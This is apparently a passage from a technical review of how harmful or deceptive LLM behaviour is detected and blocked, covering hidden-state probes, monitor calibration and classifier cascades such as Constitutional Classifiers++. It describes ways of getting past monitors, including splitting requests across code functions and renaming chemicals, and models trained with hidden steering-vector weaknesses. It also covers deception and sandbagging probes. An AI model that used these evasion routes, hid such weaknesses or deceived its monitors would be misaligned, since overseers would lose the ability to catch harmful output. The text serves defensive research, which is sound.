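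As with displacements between layers, the intermediate states cancel out, so an alarm at step n does not depend on the path the hidden state took through the conversation. Four shifts of 0.5, 0.7, −0.2 and 1.1 have the same effect as a single shift of 2.1. For a given system prompt, A(n) is a score of the current hidden state minus a constant. The individual shifts are still useful for identifying which piece of context contributed most. On the ASEval benchmark, where attackers hide one or two instructions in an otherwise harmless task, the largest shift coincided with a hidden instruction in about 80 per cent of cases for five of six models, compared with 22 to 30 per cent expected by chance.

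Harmless context also shifts the hidden state, and small shifts add up. The researchers first used the difference between the average harmful and harmless shifts as their direction. In one diagnostic run with Qwen3-8B, harmless pieces of context scored −6.0 on average, so the running total kept falling. In all 40 harmful conversations, it peaked at the first piece, before the attack had begun. The researchers therefore removed from the direction its component along the average harmless shift, as Arditi's group did with the refusal direction in hidden states. The researchers also removed the directions in which harmless shifts vary most, which mainly reflected the position in the conversation and whether a piece came from a user or a tool.

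On ASEval, this correction raised the share of attacks that DART caught from between 7 and 40 per cent to between 60 and 85 per cent, depending on the model, without any false alarms. However, there were only 40 harmless conversations per model, so the actual false positive rate could still be several per cent. On MT-AgentRisk, where every message advances the attack, DART caught all attacks even without the correction, but its false positive rate averaged 12 per cent and reached 28 per cent in one model. The researchers had fitted the direction on other conversations from the same benchmark, so an operator should expect worse results with unfamiliar tools and tasks.

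Monitoring added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step, while Qwen3-8B itself took about 3.9 seconds per step. After an alarm, DART adds a reminder that quotes the suspicious context and tells the agent not to act on it. Attack success fell from 84 to 25 per cent on MT-AgentRisk and from 97 to 52 per cent on ASEval. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent's final response was not a refusal, and the reminder explicitly asks for a refusal, so these figures do not measure how much harm the agents did.

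The reminder can also backfire. In a test with instructions to steal data, it raised the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B from 33 to 87 per cent. DART had detected the attacks, but the small model apparently treated the instruction quoted in the reminder as a new command and followed it.

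## Measuring how well a monitor works

Published monitors differ in their training data, test sets and thresholds, so their scores are rarely comparable. An operator wants to know how many harmful conversations a monitor will catch, and how many harmless ones it will flag, when real users write messages unlike those in a benchmark. A test can estimate this only if its conversations are hard to classify in the same ways as real ones.

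### Setting the threshold

A sound test needs separate data for training, calibration and testing:

1. Train the monitor on the training set.
2. Score the harmless examples in the calibration set, and choose the threshold that flags a fixed small share of them, such as 1 per cent.
3. Keep this threshold, and measure the TPR and the FPR on the test set.
4. Repeat the measurement on data from sources that supplied nothing for training or calibration.

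In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) calibrated a deception probe by setting its threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chats. They then counted how many deceptive answers it caught.

If the calibration and test data come from the same source, the threshold will fit the test better than real traffic. Kramár and colleagues avoided this when evaluating their Gemini probes. Their validation set contained no ordinary requests about programming, while the ordinary requests in their test set were all about programming. They also included conversations about security that seem to be heading towards an attack but never become malicious.

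Confirming a low FPR takes many harmless examples. If a monitor flags none of n harmless examples, its true FPR could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Guan and colleagues had only 51 safe answers for calibration, so even a threshold that flagged none of them could have had a true FPR of almost 6 per cent. They set their thresholds for an FPR of 1 per cent, but the FPRs on the test set ranged from 0.2 to 6.8 per cent. Showing that an FPR is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 harmless examples with no false alarms.

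### 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones

Harmful conversations are rare, which greatly reduces the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and that a monitor has a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 1 per cent. It raises 90 correct alarms, but it also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless conversations, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms are correct. In general, if p is the share of conversations that are harmful,

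precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

On a test set that is half harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of 99 per cent. The table shows how the result for the million conversations changes with the two rates:

| TPR | FPR | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
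| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Cutting the FPR tenfold improves precision about ninefold, whereas catching every harmful conversation would hardly improve it. A TPR of 90 per cent is optimistic at these FPRs. At an FPR of 1 per cent, McKenzie's best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations, and Geometry-Lite caught 41 per cent of harmful prompts.

An alarm with a precision of 0.9 per cent can still be useful. It raises the probability that a conversation is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 112, so an operator could pass the flagged 1 per cent of conversations to a second monitor that uses more compute. If the second monitor confirmed 95 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones, about 86 true and 100 false alarms would remain per million conversations. The second monitor would probably do worse than this, because the harmless conversations it receives are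 those that resembled harmful ones closely enough for the first monitor to flag them.

### Probes and text monitors on the same answers

Guan's group used the same 20,000 labelled answers to train four probes and one text monitor, a version of Qwen2.5-7B. They also tested a second text monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, as released. All six monitors scored Qwen2.5-32B's answers to two kinds of jailbreak, a role-play attack and one that forbids the usual words of refusal.

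The researchers tested the monitors on complete answers and also on unfinished ones, in steps of 32 characters. In the second test, an answer counted as flagged if its score ever crossed the threshold. The table gives the AUROC for complete answers and the other results for unfinished ones:

| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful answers flagged | Safe answers flagged | Median position of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
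| Mean probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 61.8% | 14.5% | 26% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 82.4% | 4.7% | 15% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16.3% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 5.8% | 3% |

On complete answers, with thresholds set for a target FPR of 1 per cent, the rolling probe and the fine-tuned text monitor each caught 92.8 per cent of the harmful answers. But the probe also flagged 6.8 per cent of the safe ones, while the text monitor flagged only 0.2 per cent. The fine-tuned text monitor performed worst of all on unfinished answers, so a high AUROC on complete answers does not guarantee good performance in live monitoring.

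On unfinished answers, neither the rolling probe nor Qwen3Guard is clearly better. Qwen3Guard flagged about 12 more of the 346 harmful answers than the probe did, but it also flagged about 10 of the 172 safe answers, compared with 3 for the probe. The researchers had only 28 safe answers for setting the alarm thresholds. Comparing the two monitors at the same false positive rate, on several thousand safe answers, would show which one detects more harmful answers. Qwen3Guard raised its alarms earlier, but as the researchers point out, an alarm's position doesn't show whether it came before the harmful content.

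An operator can't use the 1.7 per cent false positive rate to estimate false alarms across a million conversations, because every prompt in this test was an attack and the safe answers mostly came from attacks that had failed. The rate on ordinary requests, such as recipes and programming questions, could be much lower, or higher if the probe reacts to something the test did not contain.

The probe's main advantage is that it adds little computation. Guan and colleagues estimate that Qwen3Guard, which runs every token through about four billion parameters, needs about 760,000 times as much additional computation. The saving depends on reading hidden states from the model that writes the answer. When the researchers fed answers from smaller models through Qwen2.5-32B to obtain hidden states, the additional computation included a full run of the larger model, and the probes' results were less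 consistent.

All four probes read only layer 48, so the study does not test the proposal to monitor every layer. Combining layers improved detection in Sim and Park's experiments and might narrow the gap between the probes and the text monitors in this study.

### Datasets the monitor has never seen

Many published tests split each dataset at random into training and test parts. A monitor can then do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this inflates results, using 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, and ordinary prompts.

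For Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin trained logistic regression on the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the user's message. With random splits, the AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on all the others and tested on the missing one. The AUROC fell to 0.912, and three other models also lost 8 points or more:

| Model | Random splits | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
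| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Random splits make the four probes look almost identical, while unseen datasets reveal a clear difference between them.

Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can label them correctly by recognising the dataset. For example, it can label all the Enron emails harmless from their style, whatever they ask for. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the same hidden states 89 per cent of the time. But this shortcut does not explain the entire loss, because the gap was 12.5 points even on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

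Performance also varies widely between datasets, so an operator cannot use a good average to predict how the monitor will perform on a particular kind of traffic. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 91 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench when it had not trained on that dataset, but only 43 per cent of those in HarmBench. It caught 99 per cent of the prompt injections in InjecAgent, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

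Part of the fall in AUROC may come from how it was calculated. Fomin pooled the scores of probes trained on different combinations of datasets. Their scales can differ, which lowers the pooled AUROC even if each probe ranks the prompts in its own test set well. Some pooling is unavoidable, because a dataset with only one kind of prompt has no AUROC. But a shift in scale is still a failure for an operator, who must fix the threshold before the new data arrive. At a fixed threshold, accuracy on one collection of attacks fell from 99.5 to 79.4 per cent when the probe had not trained on that collection.

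Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight or training the probe to ignore the dataset. The best recovered 0.7 points. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions had no effect. The directions that identify the dataset evidently also carry some information about harm, so a builder can't delete them without losing accuracy.

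Under this stricter test, the Llama probe caught more jailbreaks than Llama Guard, a text monitor, but fewer plain harmful requests. The probe caught 60 per cent of jailbreaks and 65 per cent of plain harmful requests at an FPR of 3.7 per cent, while Llama Guard caught 29 per cent of jailbreaks and 97 per cent of plain harmful requests at an FPR of 3.0 per cent. Reading more layers doesn't remove the problem of unfamiliar data, since Geometry-Lite also lost accuracy on benchmarks that Sim and Park had held out.

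### Deception probes and changes of style

A change of style alone can make a probe useless. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes to distinguish honest from deceptive answers by Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar used system prompts to instruct the models to answer honestly or deceptively. On data in the original neutral style, every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.998.

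Kumar then tried eight different styles, such as those of a pirate, a child or an academic. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, which is no better than chance, for the 27-billion-parameter model. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the averages on the four held-out styles to 0.979 and 0.983 respectively. The hidden states already contained the necessary information, but the original training data was too narrow for the probes to learn to use it.

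The recovery is encouraging, but the probes may not be detecting deception. Between 29 and 41 per cent of the answers labelled as deceptive may not have been deceptive, because the models sometimes answered correctly even when told to lie. A probe could reach these scores by detecting the instruction to lie, which was present in every style. Testing this would require examples in which a model deceives without being told to.

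More styles also do not help a probe recognise a different kind of deception. The forum post *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* reports testing probes trained on role-play on examples of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The AUROC was below 0.5 in all five models, so the probes tended to rank the honest answers as more deceptive. Reversing their scores raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.84. However, finding out that a probe needs reversing requires labelled examples of the new kind of deception.

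*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the instruction given to the model during the probe's training accounts for 70 per cent of the differences in performance between deception probes. Probes for specific types of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration, improved accuracy by an average of 20 per cent over ten scenarios. *Telling FIBS* offers some support for broad training instead. Its deception probes, trained on 28 families of examples, were still improving when the training set grew from 39,000 to 153,000 examples, with gains in all 12 comparisons and statistically clear gains in nine.

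### Topic, wording and format

Neither a high AUROC nor a varied training set proves that a probe detects harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes a direct test in which malicious prompts were rewritten to be harmless but kept their typical patterns. In one set of results, the probes recognised more than 99 per cent of the original prompts from four collections. Their accuracy on the harmless versions was between 18 and 37 per cent, so they still classified most of them as malicious. The paper attributes these errors to the typical phrasing of the instructions and to trigger words.

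Matched pairs make such errors visible. Each pair contains a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it as closely as possible. A monitor that reacts only to the topic will give both requests about the same score. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) uses 450 hand-checked pairs and counts legitimate research and authorised security work as harmless.

Results on pairs can still flatter a monitor. Suppose three pairs have these scores:

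| Pair | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The harmful request scores higher in every pair, but no single threshold separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A threshold of 0.55 misses the harmful request in pair C and flags the harmless one in pair A. Comparing each harmful request with all three harmless ones gives an AUROC of 6/9, or 0.67. *The Entanglement Wall* therefore also tests pairs whose harmless requests have been shuffled within the same category. If the original pairs are ranked correctly more often than the shuffled ones, something the paired requests share is affecting both scores. An operator who needs one threshold for all traffic should rely on the AUROC or the TPR at a low FPR rather than the share of pairs ranked correctly.

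Matched examples can also improve the training data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) finds that standard training sets let a probe use a text's position in the conversation, or its formatting, as a clue to an attack. It proposes pairing each formatted attack with a "clean twin" that has the same position and tool output but no injected instruction. The training set also includes the attacks as plain text, so formatting alone no longer predicts the label.

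Pseudo-malicious prompts are another control. A text-only baseline, a simple classifier that is given the words but no hidden states, shows how much of a monitor's result vocabulary can explain. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) combines both controls for four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share alarming vocabulary, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. Prompt length alone gave 0.508, close to chance. The probes evidently used information beyond individual words and prompt length.

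The probes' advantage over the text-only classifier shrank on OR-Bench, a similar benchmark by other authors, where the classifier scored 0.640 and the probes between 0.669 and 0.840. The probes flagged 59 to 81 per cent of the harmful prompts, but also 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless ones that sound harmful. The threshold transferred even worse than the ranking, as one that caught 90 per cent of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of those in OR-Bench. A good result on one set of pseudo-malicious prompts, such as the 2 per cent that Manifold Trajectory Kinetics flagged, therefore needs to be confirmed on another.

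Tests of deception probes should also include, as controls, false statements made without intent to deceive. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, runs such a test on the probes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. In some examples, the model was sarcastic, played a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, or translated someone else's lie. The probes often flagged these harmless answers, which a test comparing lies only with ordinary true statements would not have revealed.

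### Auditing a whole model

Hidden states can also help developers compare entire models before release. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, estimate how well a model resists jailbreaks without generating any answers:

1. Run prepared conversations of four kinds through the model: ordinary ones, jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests, and copies of the jailbreaks in which every reply is a refusal.
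2. Before each reply, record the last token's hidden states, averaged within the lower, middle and upper layers.
3. Find the main directions in which the ordinary conversations vary. Whatever part of a hidden state lies outside them counts as deviation.
4. For each step to the next turn, measure the angle between the movement and the direction of deviation. A small angle means that the conversation is moving further from ordinary ones.
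5. Compare the distributions of these angles between two kinds of conversation, stage by stage.

The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Summing this divergence over all stages gives the Jensen–Shannon separability (JSS). Like DART, N-GLARE tracks change from turn to turn, so it provides no evidence about the path across layers.

The final score is the average of two ratios. One compares how far jailbreaks separate from ordinary conversations with how far plainly harmful requests do. The other is high if jailbreaks stay separate from the refusal versions until the end. Lin and colleagues report that, across more than 40 models, this score ranks models much as red-teaming does, in which testers attack a model and judge its answers. The score needed less than 1 per cent of the tokens and running time that red-teaming used. This comparison leaves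 out the work of writing the attack conversations, which N-GLARE takes from existing datasets.

The agreement was closest within selected groups of models, and the published scores include serious exceptions. Red-teaming gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a safety score of 80 and the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct 44, but the formula gives them 0.16 and 0.38 respectively. The ranking also depends on the chosen jailbreaks. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between jailbreak datasets was 0.54, so about 23 per cent of model pairs changed order from one dataset to another. N-GLARE is probably more useful for comparing versions of one model. In 74 per cent of runs in which the researchers fine-tuned a model to be safer, one of the JSS measures changed before the refusal rate did.

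The Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS) measures how easily a change to the hidden states makes a safe model harmful. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, define it for one prompt and one layer as

LVS = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / log(1 + ‖δ‖)

Here S rates how harmless an answer is, y is the normal answer, and y′ is the answer after an attack adds the vector δ to the hidden states. The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a vector of length 6.4 lowers the rating by 2, the LVS is 2 / log(7.4), or about 1. The model's score is the median over many prompts. A model that already gives harmful answers scores near zero because the attack can't lower its ratings much further, so an auditor has to read the LVS together with ordinary tests.

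To show why such a test might be necessary, the researchers trained modified versions of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Like the originals, the modified models refuse harmful requests, but they comply when someone adds a small fixed vector at one middle layer. Ordinary requests and direct harmful requests did not reveal the modification, and jailbreaks showed no consistent difference between the original and modified models. A probe trained on the original models separated refusals from harmful answers almost perfectly in both. It classified the modified models' refusals correctly, but it could not measure how close those models were to complying.

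At the targeted layer, the modified models' LVS was 2.5 to 3.1 times that of the originals, although the difference was statistically uncertain for Qwen. An attack that searched for its own vectors of limited size made the modified models comply with 54 to 86 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 3 to 48 per cent for the originals. Random vectors of the same size reached at most 12 per cent. Attackers could also exploit the weakness without editing hidden states. An optimised prompt suffix, tested only on Llama, succeeded in 52 per cent of cases on the modified model and 16 per cent on the original.

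A monitor that read several layers might have detected these models. At the last prompt token, their hidden states resembled those of a harmful model through the middle layers and moved back towards those of the safe model only near the output. But the training had deliberately produced this pattern, and the researchers needed a harmful version of each model to find the direction that reveals it.

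Jiang and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. They applied the same audit to four released models with safety training and found no large difference from the controls. Qwen2.5-7B showed the clearest sign of weakness, complying with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a small push along the harmful direction, compared with 8 after a random push.

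## Responding to an alarm, and training the representations directly

A monitor prevents harm only if its alarm triggers a response. When harmful conversations are rare, most alarms are false, so an operator has to choose the response partly by how it affects harmless users.

| Response | What happens after an alarm | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A fixed refusal replaces the answer | The user gets no answer |
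| Rewrite | A model writes a safe version of the answer | A second generation, and perhaps a less useful answer |
| Check again | A more accurate monitor examines the conversation | Extra compute and a short delay |
| Steer | The system changes hidden states while the model writes | Possibly a worse answer or a refusal, with no explanation |
| Fall back | A less capable model answers instead | A weaker answer |

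Anthropic used the last of these responses for biology questions to Claude Fable 5. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Opus 5 answered it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions redirected in this way and expected many false alarms. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut these fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, even from professional researchers. A fallback inconveniences a harmless user less than a refusal does, which makes such a broad classifier easier to justify.

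An operator can also act against an account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions an option to disable the company's computer-use tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. A false alarm affects all the user's later work with the tool, so this step needs better evidence than one high score.

### A second stage of checking

Checking again does the least damage when the alarm is false, and it can remove most false alarms. In the earlier example of a million conversations, a second monitor with a false positive rate of 1 per cent cut the false alarms from 9,999 to about 100 and kept 86 of the 90 true ones. This raised the share of correct alarms from 0.9 per cent to 46 per cent.

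This calculation assumes that the two stages err independently. If both react to the same alarming words, the second might wrongly confirm 10 per cent of the false alarms, leaving about 1,000, and only 8 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. The second stage also never receives the ten harmful conversations that the first missed. The two monitors should therefore rely on different evidence, and the first needs a low threshold so that it misses few harmful conversations.

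### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic published a system of this kind in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name refers to a "constitution", a list of written rules from which Anthropic generates the training examples.

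The previous generation used one text classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers got past it by scattering a request across the functions of a computer program, or by having the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities but needed 50 per cent more compute.

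They then reduced the cost with two different systems:

- **The cascade without probes** uses a small text classifier to screen all traffic and passes about 10 per cent of it to a larger one. It is 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier.
- **The final system** uses a linear probe to screen all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent to a second stage, which combines the probe with a text classifier. It is over 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier and about 8 times cheaper than the cascade without probes.

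Only part of this saving comes from having two stages. The updated text classifier in the second stage already needed just a third of the compute of the original exchange classifier, because it used a newer model and more efficient software.

The probe reads every layer. For each token t, it joins the hidden states of all layers into one long vector ψ(t), computes a weighted sum, and averages the result over the last 16 tokens:

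z(t) = w · ψ(t) + b

m(t) = (z(t − 15) + … + z(t)) / 16

The average keeps one odd token from triggering an alarm. Training poses a further problem, because each example has one label for the whole exchange while the probe has to produce a score at every token. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless paragraphs, and an ordinary loss would push their scores up too. The researchers therefore give more weight to tokens with high scores:

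loss = v(1) error(1) + … + v(T) error(T)

v(t) = e^m(t) / (e^m(1) + … + e^m(T))

The error is the usual logistic regression loss, which is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. Suppose the averaged scores at three points in an exchange are −4, −3 and 3. The third point gets 99.7 per cent of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.06, compared with 2.37 under equal weights, so training hardly changes the low scores of the harmless opening. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 3.04 instead of 1.04, so training penalises a confident false alarm more heavily. In live use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token average because it needs to store only one number.

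Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work had not gone into the training data. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 0.1 per cent of a public collection of real chats. At that threshold, about 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded. More attacks got through when they left out either the averaging or the weighting, or when the probe read fewer layers.

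The result on layers is the best evidence from a commercial model that reading many layers helps. It does not show that the order of the layers matters, because a weighted sum over all layers can measure the level of the scores as well as their change across layers. A probe that reads more layers also has more weights to fit.

The probe nearly matched a text classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. These false alarms would be a serious fault in a monitor that blocks answers, but in a first-stage monitor they only send more traffic to the second check.

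For the exchanges that the probe passes on, the system adds the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

With a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3, the total is −0.25, so the classifier can outweigh the probe. In the tests on recorded attacks, a probe combined with a text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than two text classifiers combined. The probe's scores also correlated less with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. The researchers measured this correlation on jailbreak attempts, so it does not show whether a probe and a text classifier raise false alarms on the same harmless requests.

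Real traffic provides better evidence on that point. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system in the background on conversations with Sonnet 4.5. Per million exchanges, the probe passed on about 55,000 and the second stage flagged 500, or 0.05 per cent of the traffic. The second stage confirmed fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms, so the 1 per cent in the example above is realistic for this system. But the probe passed on more than five times the share of traffic that the first monitor in the example did, and many of these exchanges were probably easy to clear. We also can't tell from the 0.05 per cent how many alarms were correct. If a million exchanges contained 100 harmful ones, at most a fifth of the 500 flags could be correct.

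The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Compute (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
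| Cascade without probes | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is far clearer than the gain in robustness. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The test conditions also changed, as attackers received practice questions for the two newest systems and four of the eight test questions were new.

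Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that gets the system to answer all eight questions at half the normal detail. Participants in the same bounty programme found none for the cascade without probes either. Experts outside the programme later did break that cascade universally, using automated tools and considerable effort.

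The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is 87 per cent lower than the first published version's 0.38 per cent. Most of that drop did not come from the probe, since Anthropic's later implementation of the old design already refused only 0.073 per cent. The company estimates the added compute at roughly 1 per cent for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

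### Blocking, rewriting and stronger steering

Guan and colleagues tested three responses to an alarm in a model whose safety training had weakened. After they trained Qwen2.5-14B with DPO, the average attack success rate (ASR) across two jailbreaks was 5.8 per cent. Fine-tuning the model on harmless instructions raised the average ASR to 50.0 per cent. They then scored each finished answer with their rolling probe and applied the response being tested if the score exceeded the threshold.

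Blocking replaced a flagged answer with a fixed refusal. Rewriting used one more generation, with an instruction to act as a safety editor. The instruction described the request and the flagged answer as untrusted data. The editor was to return a short refusal if the answer helped with something harmful, and the useful content otherwise.

| Response | ASR | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
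| None | 50.0% | 10.8% |
| Blocking | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Rewriting | 4.2% | 12.0% |

Blocking and rewriting both brought the ASR below its level before the fine-tuning. Each led to only three or four more refusals among 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Blocking lowered the ASR in every model tested, while the success of rewriting depended more on the model.

Regenerating flagged answers with stronger steering was unreliable. Guan's group tested this on a version of the model that already had a learned steering method called Flow, and at some thresholds the attack success rate (ASR) went up. After harmless fine-tuning, blocking cut the same model's ASR from 63.9 to 5.6 per cent.

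Steering was also weak without a monitor. A role-play jailbreak succeeded in an average of 41.1 per cent of cases across three models. Two methods that add a fixed direction lowered this only to 40.7 and 40.9 per cent. Flow lowered it to 30.8 per cent but raised refusals of harmless requests from 20.5 to 28.1 per cent.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, blocking worked at least as well with the text monitor Qwen3Guard as with the probe, so its success does not favour hidden states in particular. Both monitors cut the role-play attack's ASR from 18.5 to 2.2 per cent, and Qwen3Guard did better on the second attack. The probe also saved no computation here, because the researchers ran each answer through the larger Qwen2.5-32B to obtain its hidden states. The system checked only complete answers, so users would have had to wait for the whole text before seeing any of it.

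### TERM

Steering may work better if its strength adapts to each prompt. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, proposed such a method. It needs no harm or refusal direction. Instead, it measures how widely one layer spreads its attention over recent tokens:

H = −(p(1) log p(1) + … + p(K) log p(K)) / log K

Here p(1) to p(K) are the attention weights on K tokens. H is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and 1 if it is spread evenly. At each step, TERM compares the current average of H with the average for the end of the prompt, so that every prompt has its own baseline. It rescales the difference, converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and smooths it over time. The result, C, determines how much of the layer's own contribution the model keeps:

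h_new = h_in + ω (h_out − h_in)

ω = 1 − βC, but never below −1

With β = 2, a C of 0.25 halves the layer's contribution. A C of 0.8 gives an ω of −0.6, which reverses the contribution and reduces it to 60 per cent of its original size.

The researchers tested TERM against seven kinds of jailbreak and two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous:

| Model | Attacks stopped, without and with TERM | Harmless requests refused, without and with TERM |
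|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% → 97.0% | 5.6% → 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% → 98.4% | 5.0% → 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% → 89.3% | 13.7% → 6.8% |

The best of seven other defences stopped between 86 and 92 per cent of the attacks. With TERM, Llama wrote at 94.3 per cent of its normal speed. On ordinary instructions, a judge preferred TERM's answers about as often as the unmodified model's.

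Defences rarely reduce both kinds of error, and the gains do not hold in every model. The share of attacks stopped rose from 44.6 to 87.0 per cent in Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 66.7 to 68.4 per cent in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-14B, it rose from 72.7 to 79.1 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 2.9 to 7.4 per cent.

It is also unclear why the method works. Widely spread attention is not in itself a sign of harm, and Dang and colleagues do not treat it as one. When they removed the per-prompt baseline, the model refused 77.8 per cent of harmless requests, so much of the selectivity comes from the calibration. They chose the layer by how well attention separated harmful requests from school mathematics problems, which are easy to tell apart. They did not test attackers who know about the defence or attacks spread over several turns.

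### Circuit breakers

A developer can also change the hidden states permanently, by training the model. The best-known early method is circuit breaking, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). It compares the model during training with a frozen copy of the original:

loss = a × max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) on harmful text + b × ‖h_new − h_old‖ on harmless text

The first term pushes the hidden states for harmful text away from the original ones until the two are at right angles. The second keeps the hidden states for other text unchanged. This other text included refusals, and without them the model became more robust but less capable.

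*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) soon reported that the original evaluation may have overestimated robustness to attacks that directly change the vectors of the input tokens. In *AnchorRep* (2026), Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B with jailbreaks optimised on other models. None succeeded against the version with circuit breakers, but when that version was given OR-Bench's harmless requests that sound harmful, 77 per cent of its answers were gibberish. In Mistral-7B the figure was 22 per cent.

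The usual measure of over-refusal did not show this. It fell by 48.6 points in Llama because gibberish does not count as a refusal. The score on a general conversation benchmark fell by only 0.18 points, so the damage seems concentrated on requests with alarming vocabulary. Monitors raise false alarms on the same requests, but when the representations are trained directly, no second check can restore the answer.

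### Refusal feature adversarial training

In adversarial training, a developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. Finding good attack prompts takes a great deal of compute. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) uses less compute by removing the refusal direction from the model's hidden states instead of searching for prompts. In three models, successful attacks of four kinds tended to move the hidden states against this direction, and most of the attacks failed when the researchers restored the original component along it. Removing the direction should therefore have much the same effect as an attack.

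Their method, ReFAT, removes it for a random share p of the harmful training requests:

loss = −p log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

The model therefore has to learn to refuse without its most obvious sign of harm. Because training changes the direction, the researchers recalculated it every four steps. They removed it only during training.

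The table shows attack success rates before and after ReFAT. GCG optimises a suffix, while PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answers.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Direction removed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
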